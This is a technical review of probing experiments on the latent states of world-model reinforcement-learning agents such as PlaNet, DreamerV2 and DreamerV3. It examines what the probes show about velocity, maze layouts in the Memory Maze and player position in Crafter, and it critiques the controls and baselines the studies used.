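PlaNet's developers were the first to probe RSSM. *Introducing PlaNet*, Google Research's blog post about the agent, says that compressing images lets the agent learn abstract features such as the positions and velocities of objects. In the appendix of the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues tested this idea by freezing the agent's dynamics model and training small neural networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and reward from the latent during open-loop rollouts. They concluded that the latent contains most of the information about the underlying system, and that the model predicts it accurately beyond the 12-step planning horizon.

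PlaNet repeats each action for two to eight simulator steps and receives only the last of the resulting images. Twelve model steps therefore cover between 24 and 96 of an episode's 1,000 simulator steps:

| Task | Simulator steps per action | Planning horizon in simulator steps | PlaNet's score | Same planner with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing-up | 8 | 96 | 821 | 850 |
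| Reacher, easy version | 4 | 48 | 832 | 964 |
| Cheetah, running | 4 | 48 | 662 | 656 |
| Finger, spinning | 2 | 24 | 700 | 825 |
| Cup, catching a ball | 4 | 48 | 930 | 993 |
| Walker, walking | 2 | 24 | 951 | 994 |

PlaNet's scores are indirect evidence that its latents hold positions and velocities. It reached about 85 per cent or more of the scores that the same search achieved with the simulator itself, and a planner could hardly swing up a pole or catch a ball using latents that held no information about positions and velocities. But the scores don't show which of these variables the latents hold, or how precisely.

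The probing result is a figure with a short caption. Neither the caption nor the text gives the task, the rollout length or a score, so "accurately" could mean an R² of 0.99 or 0.8. The reward is the least informative of the three targets because PlaNet already trains its latent to predict it. PlaNet is never trained to predict positions or velocities, although the reward for running depends on forward speed.

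The appendix reports that after five context images, a version of the model trained with latent overshooting predicted the cheetah's images with pixel accuracy for 50 steps, or 200 simulator steps. The decoder's weights can supply the cheetah's shape but not its changing posture, so the posture must have come from the latent.

### Missing controls

Hafner and colleagues used only nonlinear probes and did not report results for h_t and z_t separately. They also did not compare the trained model with an untrained one, which matters especially for velocity. If a random recurrent network retains traces of its last two inputs, a probe can estimate velocity by subtracting one position from the other. Subtraction is linear, so even an accurate linear probe wouldn't show that the model learned to compute velocity during training.

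The paper also doesn't report how the probe's training and test data were separated. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Frozen in a Frame* that this can matter a lot. They probed JEPAs, which are decoder-free models that predict representations of future images. A probe reached a spurious R² of about 0.86 when individual frames were shuffled between the training and test sets, but velocity scores on all four benchmarks were slightly below zero when the data were split by whole episodes.

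### Why velocity is the telling variable

Without motion blur, a simulator draws each image from the current positions q alone. If g is the drawing function and E an image encoder, the encoder's output E(g(q)) depends only on q. Two carts at the same place, one moving left and the other right, produce identical images, so no encoder can distinguish them, however large it is or however long it trains.

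Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this on LeWorldModel, a JEPA that represents each image separately. Linear probes recovered positions with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98, but all velocity scores were between −0.005 and 0. A latent can therefore score high on position without encoding velocity at all. PlaNet's h_t can hold velocity because it also receives information from earlier images and actions.

The argument about single images doesn't explain why the same probes also failed on the representations of two or three successive images. The benchmarks probably contributed to this failure. One of them, PushT, applies maximal damping at every step, so objects keep little momentum. In recordings from Reacher, a two-jointed arm, random torques changed the velocity faster than images arrived. Velocity is a useful test of memory only if it lasts long enough to show up across several images.

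A single posture can also reveal velocity if the agent moves in a regular way. Suppose two joints swing steadily, a quarter of a cycle apart, with angles A cos(ωt) and A sin(ωt). The first joint's velocity is −Aω sin(ωt), which is −ω times the second joint's angle, so a linear probe could predict it perfectly from one image. If only one joint swings, it passes through each angle equally often in both directions, so the best guess of its velocity from the angle alone is zero.

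A velocity probe therefore needs a second baseline, the score of the same probe given the true positions as input. In the LeWorldModel data, true positions explained at most 8 per cent of the variance in velocity. They could explain much more for a trained cheetah or walker, and Hafner and colleagues did not report this baseline.

Where velocity does persist, a model gains from using more than two images. If each image fixes the position with an independent error of standard deviation σ, and successive images are one time unit apart, the velocity estimated by fitting a straight line through k images has an error variance of

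12σ² / (k(k² − 1)).

Suppose velocity, in distance per frame, is estimated by fitting a straight line to positions from consecutive images, and each position has an independent error with variance σ². The velocity estimate then has an error variance of 2σ² with two images and 0.1σ² with five, so the typical error is about 4.5 times smaller with five. This assumes constant velocity, and recorded actions can help when the velocity changes. PlaNet's images have only 64 by 64 pixels and 32 brightness levels per colour channel, which limits the precision of each position and makes the extra images more useful.

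Zhang and colleagues also tested for velocity without a probe. They built pairs of states with identical positions and opposite velocities, and measured how far apart a model's predictions for the two moved, relative to the true distance. A model that received only the current image predicted the same future for both, so its ratio was zero. A version with a GRU running over three images scored 0.62 for a freely moving ball, 1.07 for a pendulum and 0.69 for a cart with a pole. Its recurrent state must have carried information about motion, although the ratio doesn't show whether the predictions moved in the right directions.

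They argue that one cannot read position or motion separately from such a recurrent state. But for this version they probed for velocity only in the single-image representation, where the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04, and not in the GRU state. PlaNet's diagnostics are evidence against their claim, since separate probes read positions and velocities from the same latent.

### A cart outside the picture

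In cartpole swing-up, the cart's position can also be hidden, and Hafner and colleagues say the agent must memorise the cart while it is out of view. To do this, the model needs the cart's velocity as well as its last visible position and the actions taken since then. If the velocity estimate is off by 2 per cent of the image width per step, the position estimate will be off by 10 per cent after five steps, even if the model predicts the effect of every action correctly.

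An open-loop rollout makes this problem harder, because the model receives no images that could show whether the cart has returned. Accurate position predictions in such a rollout would be evidence that the starting latent also contained velocity.

A direct test of remembered position would score the probe only on images that show neither the cart nor the pole, because a visible pole shows roughly where the cart is. The baseline would be a guess based on the side where the cart left the picture and the time since it left. The PlaNet paper reports no such test, so its only evidence of remembered position on cartpole is the agent's high score.

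### Removing one part of the latent

Hafner and colleagues compared model designs using five training runs per task and ten test episodes per run. Models with only the deterministic GRU or only the stochastic state did worse than the full RSSM, and the GRU-only agent failed to learn.

The paper's poster attributes this to the deterministic state's memory and the stochastic state's ability to represent several futures. The paper adds that noise may give the planner a safety margin. A planner using a deterministic model can choose actions that look good only because of a small error in the model. With noisy predictions, it is more likely to choose actions that work over a range of outcomes.

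*On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) offers a different explanation for the deterministic part. PlaNet infers each latent from the images up to that moment and never revises it in light of later ones. Suppose a stationary cart is hidden behind a screen, and the model's estimate of its position has a standard deviation of 10 cm. The screen then disappears, and the next image shows exactly where the cart is. PlaNet's training doesn't correct the earlier estimate, so the transition model has to account for the difference by learning that a stationary cart can jump 10 cm or more in one step.

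If the model predicted independent jumps of that size at every step, its uncertainty about the position would grow to about 35 cm (10 × √12) over a 12-step rollout. Becker and Neumann suggest that such overestimated uncertainty may make a purely stochastic model unstable, and that the deterministic path compensates for this. Hafner and colleagues also think that a purely stochastic RSSM has trouble retaining information, but they attribute this to repeated sampling, whereas Becker and Neumann suspect that training makes the samples too noisy.

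Becker and Neumann tested the underlying effect on 1,000 sequences they generated from a simple linear system with four state variables and known noise. The learned model greatly overestimated the transition noise (true variance 0.01) with PlaNet's type of inference, but recovered the right value when inference also used later observations. The experiment establishes the effect in a small system without a deterministic path, but doesn't measure its size in a trained PlaNet agent.

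Becker and Neumann then built a model that uses later observations during training, has no deterministic path, and uses dropout, which randomly switches off units to represent the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. Over ten training runs per task, agents with this model matched RSSM agents on PlaNet's six tasks and on eight tasks for Dreamer. The new model did better than the RSSM when parts of the scene were hidden or some images were withheld. Without dropout, it couldn't compete with the RSSM on the standard tasks. Letting an otherwise ordinary RSSM use later images during training lowered its scores, so correcting the inference alone was not enough.

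*Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (Jain, Sujit and colleagues, 2022) also presents a model without a separate deterministic state, which performed comparably to DreamerV2. The model uses random binary gates to choose which numbers in the latent to update, and copies the others unchanged. Becker and Neumann's model uses a formula to pass the mean and variance of its estimate forward during inference. Both models can therefore carry a value forward without resampling it at every step. Their success shows that an agent can work without a separate h_t, but it doesn't refute the memory explanation.

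### Why an ablation does not locate a variable

These experiments don't show where a full RSSM stores velocity. When researchers remove h_t and retrain the agent, the new model has to store whatever it remembers elsewhere, and the full model may not use the same location. The GRU-only agent's failure doesn't show that its latent lacked precise velocities, because the planner might have exploited other errors in the model.

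Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to performance. Zhang and colleagues added a separate motion code, computed from the differences between successive images, to a JEPA and tested the model on tasks that required stopping at a goal. A linear probe's predictions from this code had a correlation of 0.88 with true velocity on the pendulum and 0.30 on the cart with a pole. Yet when the planner could correct its actions along the way, the final distance from the goal fell more on the cart, by 64 per cent compared with 55 per cent on the pendulum. When the planner had to carry out a single plan without corrections, the distance fell more on the pendulum, by 69 per cent compared with 31 per cent on the cart.

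Finding where PlaNet stores velocity would require probing h_t and z_t separately in the same trained model. Training should favour storing it in h_t, because there it improves the next forecast. The StarWM paper likewise says that h_t can in principle track persistent dynamics while z_t absorbs unpredictable variation, but this describes the design rather than a measured result.

### Later work on joint positions

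The later studies closest to PlaNet's diagnostic measured something different. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) trained world models to separate useful information from distractions such as moving backgrounds. The tests used variants of the DeepMind Control Suite and RoboDesk, a simulated robot at a desk, and included predicting joint positions. The paper's model did better at this than raw observations and earlier methods. A single image can show joint positions, so the result reflects how well the model filters out distractions, not whether it remembers motion. Because the world model was modified, the result also can't stand in for a score on an ordinary Dreamer latent.

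*Biased Dreams* reports that adding a decoder for the body's state to Dreamer hardly changed its performance. This may be because Dreamer's latent already held the body's state or because the extra information didn't help the agent act, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Researchers could now run the missing controls on PlaNet without retraining it. *PlaNet on DeepMind Control Suite (RGB, seed 0)* provides public checkpoints from a reproduction that used the original settings and 1,000 episodes per task. The checkpoints cover cartpole swing-up, the easy reacher task and cheetah running, so researchers could test a hidden cart as well as joint velocities. Each task has only one training run, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

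## Wall layouts and objects out of view in the Memory Maze

In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) built the Memory Maze, a set of 3D mazes in which each image shows only a small part of the surroundings. They probed the latent of DreamerV2's RSSM for the wall layout and the locations of coloured objects. They also ran two controls, a baseline without memory and an untrained network. The PlaNet paper has neither control and reports no probe score for anything outside the image.

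### The mazes and the recordings

An agent in the Memory Maze receives a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels. The image's border matches the colour of one object in the maze, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for touching that object. The border then changes to the colour of the next target, which the environment picks at random. Walls and objects stay in place throughout an episode, but each episode has a new maze. An agent that remembers where it saw each object can take the shortest path to it instead of searching again every time.

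Many older memory tasks required the agent to remember only one bit, such as whether to turn left or right at the end of a corridor. Others let the agent work out its location from a single image, as DeepMind Lab does by showing a skyline in the background. In the Memory Maze, the agent has to combine what it has seen and done over time.

The mazes come in four sizes. The smallest, 9x9, has three objects in three or four rooms, and its episodes last 1,000 steps, a little over four minutes at four steps per second. The largest, 15x15, has six objects in nine rooms, and its episodes last 4,000 steps.

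For the probing experiments, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 episodes in 9x9 mazes and another 30,000 in 15x15 mazes, each 1,000 steps long. A scripted planner walked to randomly chosen points, with noise added to its actions. They used the planner instead of a trained agent to get varied data that would not favour one kind of model. The planner also removes a shortcut for the probe, because a trained agent tends to walk towards its target, and its movements could reveal where the target is even if the latent held no memory of it.

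The evaluation used 1,000 held-out episodes of each maze size. Since every episode has its own maze, the probe could not score well by storing the training layouts in its weights.

### What the probe received and predicted

Pasukonis and colleagues trained the RSSM on the recorded images and actions, then froze it and fitted a probe. The deterministic state h_t had 2,048 units and the stochastic state z_t had 32 variables of 32 classes each, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The probe had four hidden layers of 1,024 units each and roughly six million weights.

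For walls, the probe predicted whether each tile of the maze grid was a wall, and the score is the percentage of tiles it got right. For objects, it predicted each object's position relative to the agent, and the score is the mean squared error.

The scores cover only the second half of each episode. Early in an episode the agent hasn't yet seen most of the maze, so even a perfect memory would not contain the layout. By step 500, the error had levelled off.

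The RSSM's deterministic state was more than three times as wide as in DreamerV2's Atari version, and its KL term had a weight of 1 instead of 0.1. Both differences could affect the scores, because the higher KL weight penalizes storing unpredictable details more heavily and the wider state gives the network more room to keep what it has stored.

### Scores against the baselines

| Input to the probe | Walls, 9x9 | Walls, 15x15 | Object error, 9x9 | Object error, 15x15 |
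|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| RSSM | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| Separate image encoder and GRU, state carried over | 90.0% | 80.2% | 7.8 | 34.9 |
| RSSM, state carried over | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Supervised oracle | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

The constant guess is right for roughly 80 per cent of the tiles because most tiles are the same in nearly every maze. The current-image baseline has no memory. The supervised oracle is a GRU network whose head is trained jointly with the rest of the model to predict the walls or objects. Its score estimates how much of this information such a network can hold when it is trained specifically to predict it.

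In a 9x9 maze, which has 81 tiles, the current-image probe gets about 13 tiles wrong on average. The best RSSM gets about 5 wrong, and the oracle gets almost none wrong. In a 15x15 maze, which has 225 tiles, the current-image probe gets about 48 wrong and the best RSSM gets 44 wrong.

The fraction of the gap between the current-image baseline and the oracle that the RSSM closes is a fairer measure of memory than the raw percentages. For walls in the small maze, this fraction is (94.0 − 84.1) / (99.7 − 84.1), or about 63 per cent.

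| Share of the gap closed | Walls, 9x9 | Walls, 15x15 | Objects, 9x9 | Objects, 15x15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM | 31% | 13% | 53% | 36% |
| RSSM, state carried over | 63% | 18% | 65% | 48% |

The RSSM reaches 80.5 per cent accuracy on the large maze, which closes less than a fifth of the gap to the oracle and about 8 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The oracle itself gets 26 tiles wrong. Its errors may come from the limits of its own memory, or from parts of the maze that the planner hadn't visited, since the recordings were only a quarter as long as a normal 15x15 episode.

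### Training with carried-over state

DreamerV2 normally trains on short sequences and resets h_t to zero at the start of each one. Here the sequences were 48 steps (12 seconds) long. During evaluation, the model runs through all 1,000 steps without a reset, so it has to keep information for much longer than in training.

Pasukonis and colleagues therefore also trained the RSSM with truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT). This method trains on the pieces of an episode in order and starts each piece from the previous piece's final latent. They combined pieces from 32 episodes in each batch to keep the data varied.

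As in DreamerV3, the gradient stops at the start of each piece. But the latent may already contain information from earlier pieces, and the network can learn to use that information and keep it through the current piece. With a reset every 48 steps, the network is never trained to do this.

Carrying over the state cut the number of wrong tiles in the small maze from about nine to five. In the large maze it corrected only about one more tile out of 225, but this difference is larger than the variation between the three training runs. Object error fell by 25 per cent in the small maze and 14 per cent in the large one.

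The training method mattered at least as much as the architecture. The simpler GRU model, trained with carried-over state, beat the ordinary RSSM on all four measures. When the RSSM was also trained with carried-over state, it beat the GRU model, and Pasukonis and colleagues credit the RSSM's stochastic bottleneck. But the comparison doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect, because the RSSM trains its image encoder together with its recurrent network, while the GRU model uses an encoder trained separately on single images. The GRU model's probe also received only the hidden state, without the code for the current image.

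### How much of the work the probe does

A probe with six million weights might do much of the computation itself rather than just read the answer from the latent. To check this, Pasukonis and colleagues varied the depth of the probe that predicts the small maze's walls. A linear probe did poorly, accuracy rose up to four layers, and further layers added little.

The linear probe could have failed even if the latent encodes walls in a simple way. Suppose one unit of h_t is active whenever there is a wall two cells ahead of the agent. The maze tile containing that wall depends on the agent's position and heading. A linear probe gives each unit a fixed weight in its prediction for each tile, so it can't match the same unit to different tiles as the agent moves. A linear probe for wall positions relative to the agent would be a fairer test of how simply the latent encodes walls.

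When trained on an RSSM with random weights, the four-layer probe scored only marginally better than the 80.8 per cent achieved by a constant guess. Almost all of the trained model's advantage over that guess therefore comes from training the RSSM, and a large probe alone is not enough to recover the layout. This control is more informative than the plateau in accuracy as probes get deeper, which could also occur if deeper probes were harder to train. Both tests covered only the walls of the small maze, so they don't show how much the probe contributes to the object scores.

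*Grid or Nodes?* (2026) instead restricts the probe. It studies a different world model, FloWM, whose memory stores features in a grid of cells, and uses two probes to look for coloured blocks in that memory. One is a convolutional network with 7.06 million parameters for each block colour, more than half the size of FloWM itself. The other is a linear map with 1,282 parameters that scores each cell using only that cell's features, so it can find a block only if the memory stores it in the correct cell. The linear probe can't be used on an RSSM, because h_t has no cells that correspond to places.

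### The agent's own position

The probe also received the agent's true position and heading. Pasukonis and colleagues included them because the wall layout is in maze coordinates, which the agent can't infer from its first-person images. The wall scores therefore don't test whether the latent encodes the agent's location. A latent could hold an accurate map of the walls around the agent, and the probe would use the true position to place that map in the maze. Testing for location requires a probe without this input, like the one used later on DreamerV3 in the game Crafter.

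The object probe should not need this input, because object locations are already relative to the agent. The paper describes it as an input to the probe in general, but a rough calculation suggests that the object probe made little use of it.

Suppose the agent and an object are each equally likely to be anywhere in a square maze with sides of w cells. The offset between them along each axis then has variance w²/6, half from the agent's position and half from the object's. Over both axes, the expected squared distance is w²/3, which is 27 for the small maze and 75 for the large one. The constant guesses had errors close to these, 23.9 and 64.8, so the reported errors are probably squared distances in cells.

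Half of this variation comes from the agent's own position. A probe given only the agent's position and heading could always guess the middle of the maze, and its error would be about half that of the constant guess, or 12 in the small maze and 32 in the large one. The current-image probe did worse, with errors of 17.2 and 56.2, so either its input lacked the true position or it failed to use it.

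This gives a second standard for judging the RSSM. In the small maze, its error of 6.2, a typical miss of 2.5 cells, is well below 12, so the latent must contain information about the objects. In the large maze, its error of 33.8 is about what the probe would get if the latent held only the agent's place in the maze. The RSSM may well remember some objects there, but its score doesn't show that. A baseline given only the true position and heading would replace this estimate with a measurement.

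### Training the latent on object locations

The mazes are also a reinforcement learning task, so Pasukonis and colleagues could test whether better memory leads to higher scores. They trained DreamerV2 agents for 100 million steps, with five runs for each maze size. In one version, they added the loss for predicting object locations and let its gradient shape the latent, which made the predictor a jointly trained head rather than a probe.

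| Average return | 9x9 | 11x11 | 13x13 | 15x15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, trained on object locations | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Shortest path with full map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |

In the smallest maze, the extra loss had little effect because the agent was already close to the maximum. It raised returns by 42 per cent in the 11x11 maze, 74 per cent in the 13x13 and 163 per cent in the 15x15. If the latent had already held accurate object locations in a form the actor could use, the extra loss should have made little difference. Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that memory was limiting the agent's performance.

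The result also suggests that the RSSM could hold more information than ordinary training put into it, since the architecture stayed the same. The supervised oracle supports this too, because its GRU had 2,048 units, like the RSSM's, but its object error in the large maze was 9.2 instead of 33.8.

Better memory may explain only part of the gain. The extra loss also teaches the model to judge the distance and direction of objects in view, and it gives a training signal at every step, while rewards are rare. Training with a loss on only the visible objects would separate these effects from memory, but the paper doesn't report that experiment. It also doesn't report how accurately the agents' latents encoded object locations with and without the extra loss. The probing scores don't measure this because they come from models trained on the scripted recordings.

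Even with the extra training, the agent scored lower in the largest maze than IMPALA, which has no world model and scored 17.7. Pasukonis and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training encourages its network to keep only what matters for reward, while Dreamer's training encourages its world model to keep as much information as possible.

### Longer predictions and better maps

*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why ordinary world-model training might fail to capture the layout. The next image usually looks much like the last few, so a model can predict it well from those alone, and training on the prediction error does little to make the network retain anything older. An image many steps ahead may show a different part of the surroundings, and predicting it requires information about the layout.

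They tested this in Random City, a 3D environment with coloured boxes placed at random on a plane. A recurrent network formed what they called a belief state from first-person images. A second network, SimCore, started from that state and simulated forward using only the agent's actions, and the model had to predict the image at the end. They varied the maximum length of these simulations during training. Separate decoders read the agent's position, its heading and an overhead map from the belief state without affecting it. Pasukonis and colleagues built on this approach, partly because the earlier study had not released its data or code.

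Longer simulations improved the estimates of both the position and the map, but only up to a certain length. The most accurate map came from combining an expressive image-generating model with an external memory that merges new information with what it already stores. The map's squared error was about 117 with simulations of up to 12 steps, compared with about 160 for a contrastive model trained one step ahead.

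The contrastive model gave the most accurate positions but poor maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that precise positions help it distinguish moments within an episode, while superficial differences are enough to distinguish cities. High probe accuracy on the agent's location therefore does not guarantee that the latent contains a map.

Another memory in the study kept every past vector in a separate slot. It must have contained at least as much information, but the decoder produced worse maps from it. Gregor and colleagues thought the information was probably there but hard to extract. They also found that in a larger, more natural landscape, an agent's approximate map gradually lost places the agent had not seen for a while.

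None of these models was an RSSM, but the argument also applies to RSSMs because their priors are trained to predict only one step ahead. This would explain the weak memory for walls that Pasukonis and colleagues found in the large maze. They didn't try training on longer predictions, so the Memory Maze results don't test the explanation directly.

### Later probing scores

The best later probing scores come from models that replace the GRU with a state space model, a recurrent network whose hidden state updates linearly. In *Facing Off World Model Backbones*, Deng, Park and Ahn (2023) tested two such models, S4WM and S5WM, named after their layer types. They also tested a transformer and reran the RSSM using DreamerV3's code.

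| Model | Walls, 9x9 | Walls, 15x15 | Object error, 9x9 | Object error, 15x15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5WM | 98.3% | 81.8% | 1.8 | 25.3 |
| RSSM, state carried over | 95.0% | 81.7% | 5.4 | 32.6 |
| S4WM | 88.4% | 80.2% | 8.9 | 34.8 |
| Transformer | 86.4% | 79.8% | 10.2 | 35.1 |

The RSSM scores are slightly better than the original scores. S5WM nearly solves the small maze. In the large maze, its object error falls below the 32 expected from the agent's position alone, but its wall score is hardly better than the RSSM's.

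S4WM's low score is surprising because its imagined images were much more accurate than the RSSM's. In a test with four rooms, the models observed 501 steps of a tour through the maze and then imagined the next 500 from actions alone. Both models reconstructed the observed images well. The mean squared error of the imagined images was 44 for S4WM and 219 for the RSSM, which got many wall colours, object colours and object positions wrong.

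Deng and colleagues suggest that they probed the wrong part of S4WM. In a GRU, h_t is both the output and the memory passed to the next step. A state space model separates these, and the S4WM probe received the output and z_t. The hidden state, which carries the memory, was typically 64 times larger, too large to probe in practice. S5WM's hidden state is about as large as h_t, so they could probe it directly. S5WM's higher score may therefore come partly from probing a different vector and partly from better memory, since S5WM also produced more accurate imagined images than S4WM.

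Results from a full agent support the first explanation. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) put a state space model into DreamerV3 to make an agent called Recall to Imagine (R2I). In tasks that needed memory, learning could break down when the actor received the state space model's output and z_t, but worked when it received the hidden state and z_t. DreamerV3 did about as well as DreamerV2 in the Memory Maze, so the newer version's other improvements didn't solve the memory problem.

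Some later studies used the mazes without probes. *On Memory* (2025) compares imagined sequences of up to 50 steps with the true images and their latents. *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (2025) has a model retrace a path to its starting point and scores 400 predicted frames. These tests avoid the problem of an overly powerful probe, but they show memory only of places the chosen path revisits.

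### The best agents in 2026

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) raised the scores further by continuing to train the agent during evaluation. The agent starts each episode with a fresh copy of its trained weights, then updates the world model, actor and critic as it explores, using a mixture of new experience and old training data. The image encoder and decoder stay fixed.

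| Average return | 9x9 | 11x11 | 13x13 | 15x15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, state carried over | 32.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 | 6.0 |
| The same, trained during the episode | 32.5 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 7.9 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 42.0 |
| The same, trained during the episode | 33.8 | 52.4 | 63.0 | 54.1 |
| Human player | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |

R2I beats the human player in the three smaller mazes, though the human score comes from one person playing ten episodes per maze. Training during the episode raises R2I's score in the largest maze to 54.1, still below the human score. The benefit grows as the agent collects experience, and after 4,000 steps it earned rewards 53.7 per cent faster than without this training.

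Burchi and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone could explain the gain by running the same number of updates on only old training data, in a two-dimensional version of the largest maze. DreamerV3's return rose only from 46.2 to 47.0, compared with 185.0 when the updates included data from the current episode.

This method stores part of the agent's memory of a maze in the network's weights, where a probe on the latent can't read it directly. The weights also differ between episodes, so the same values of h_t may mean different things in two mazes. A probe fitted across many episodes could therefore score worse even though the agent remembers more.

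## Map position and elapsed time in DreamerV3 on Crafter

The wall probe in the Memory Maze received the agent's true position as an input, so its scores don't show whether an RSSM tracks the agent's position. Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa tested this in the game Crafter in *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, a project for a 2024 course on world models. They probed DreamerV3's latent for the agent's map coordinates and for elapsed time, and found no trace of either in h_t and a weak trace of position in z_t.

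The paper's description of its procedure suggests that there was nothing for h_t to retain, so this result may only appear to contradict the expectation that training puts remembered quantities into h_t.

### Keeping track of position in Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a simplified 2D relative of Minecraft. The player looks for food and water, collects materials, builds tools and fights monsters. The map has 64 by 64 cells, but the agent's image shows only the 9 by 7 cells around the player, about 1.5 per cent of the map, with the inventory displayed below them. Each episode has a new map and lasts up to 10,000 steps.

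The agent never receives its coordinates, but researchers can read them from the game. Hafner suggested evaluating what a model has learned by predicting such hidden information from its latent.

An agent could work out its position by adding up its moves. Crafter's source code always starts the player at the centre of the map, so the coordinates equal the player's displacement from the start plus a constant. The actions alone aren't enough, because a player who walks into a tree or a lake turns to face it but stays in place. The model also has to detect whether the scenery shifted.

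A model can estimate position by adding up moves, make occasional errors, and still get a high R². Suppose it gets one move in a hundred wrong, and each error shifts its estimate by one cell in a random direction. After 1,000 moves, the typical error along each axis is √5, or about 2.2 cells. The coordinates in Nonaka and colleagues' data had a standard deviation of about 11.6 cells, so R² would still be about 0.96.

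Landmarks can correct such mistakes, but only if the agent remembers where it first saw them, since a tree or lake may be anywhere on a new map. The edge of the map is an exception. The game draws the cells beyond it in plain grey, so a single image with a grey strip on the left shows that the player is within four cells of the western edge.

Training only weakly encourages the RSSM to store absolute coordinates. Predicting the next image requires information about what lies just outside the view, which the RSSM can store relative to the player. Absolute position mainly helps predict when the map's grey edge will appear. A low score from a well-run probe would therefore be informative but not very surprising.

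### The probes and their scores

Nonaka and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with its default settings and saved the image, the player's coordinates and an "episode count" every 100 steps. They then passed images through the trained model and collected 9,712 samples each of h_t and z_t. They fitted a ridge probe and a two-layer network with 256 hidden units to h_t and z_t separately, using a random 80 per cent of the samples, and tested on the rest.

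| Training steps, as labelled | Latent | R², ridge probe | R², two-layer probe | Root-mean-square error, ridge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | h_t | −0.0004 | −0.001 | 11.6 cells |
| 1.1 | z_t | 0.22 | 0.23 | 10.3 cells |
| 1.6 | h_t | −0.003 | −0.005 | 12.3 cells |
| 1.6 | z_t | 0.23 | 0.24 | 10.8 cells |

The errors and the R² values are consistent. The R² for h_t is about zero, so its error of 11.6 cells is about equal to the standard deviation of the coordinates. The error of 10.3 cells for z_t then gives an R² of 1 − (10.3/11.6)², or 0.21, which matches the reported 0.22 apart from rounding. The typical error was only 1.3 cells smaller with z_t than with h_t.

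Nonaka and colleagues conclude that z_t encodes position linearly and better than h_t does. They also say that the nonlinear probe improved the scores for h_t, and infer that h_t holds spatial and temporal information nonlinearly. Their tables don't support this. For position, the nonlinear probe scored slightly lower than the ridge probe on h_t at both stages of training. For time, it raised one of the two h_t scores, from −0.0005 to −0.0003, and lowered the other. All eight h_t scores are below zero.

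Differences this small are noise. Always guessing the mean of the fitting samples gives a slightly negative R² on new data, because that mean differs a little from the mean of the test samples. With about 7,770 samples for fitting and 1,942 for testing, the expected R² is −(1/7,770 + 1/1,942), or about −0.0006. The h_t scores at the first stage are close to this value.

### Why h_t may have been empty

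Nonaka and colleagues write that they passed "randomly sampled image vectors" through the model. If each image entered the model with no earlier images or actions, h_t would be the same starting vector every time, because it depends only on earlier steps. A probe that always receives the same input can only return a constant, and its R² would be about −0.0006 whatever DreamerV3 had learned.

This is an inference from the paper's wording and scores, since Nonaka and colleagues don't say how they set the earlier latent. The data they list also support it, because without actions, and with images 100 steps apart, they would not have been enough to replay an episode properly.

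The scores of 0.22 for z_t and zero for h_t also suggest that h_t had not received the preceding images. In a proper replay, h_t contains a forecast of the current image. The player moves at most one cell per step, so if z_t contains information about position because a map edge is in view, h_t should contain nearly as much from the previous image. Mismatched labels could also produce a score of zero, but the same coordinates worked for z_t.

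On this reading, the experiment says nothing about DreamerV3's memory.

### What the score for z_t may reflect

Without history, z_t depends only on the current image, so its R² of 0.22 is roughly the image-only baseline that the study otherwise lacks. The map edges alone could account for this score.

A probe that detects the map's edges and predicts the centre everywhere else could explain 22 per cent of the variance in the coordinates if an edge were in view along each axis in only 3.3 per cent of the samples. The variance is 11.6², or about 135, and 22 per cent of that is about 30. A player who can see an edge is about 30 cells from the centre along that axis, so each such sample contributes about 30², or 900, to the squared deviation, and 30 divided by 900 is 3.3 per cent.

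That share is plausible. The mean absolute error of the constant guess was 8.5 cells, about 0.73 of its root-mean-square error. For a bell curve this ratio would be 0.80, so more samples lie far from the centre than a bell curve would predict. A double-exponential distribution with the same mean absolute error would put about 3 per cent of samples 29 or more cells out. The direction the player faces is also visible in the image, so it requires no memory either, and it may add a little because a player who keeps walking west tends to end up in the west.

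The random split may also have raised the score, because a probe can learn a lake's coordinates from one image and recognise the lake in a test image from the same episode. The small advantage of the nonlinear probe suggests that memorising individual places added little to the score, but only a split by whole episodes would rule out this effect. Nonaka and colleagues also chose the nonlinear probe's weight decay by how well the probe performed, but they don't say on which data. If they used the test samples, the nonlinear probe's scores are slightly too high.

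### An unclear time target

The scores for elapsed time all lie between −0.026 and 0.006 for both parts of the latent. The probe's target is less clear, because Nonaka and colleagues call it "elapsed time" and mention an episode's length as a source of temporal information, but also say that the probe predicts "episode counts". The two time tables have the same caption, which names the nonlinear probe, although one presumably reports the ridge probe.

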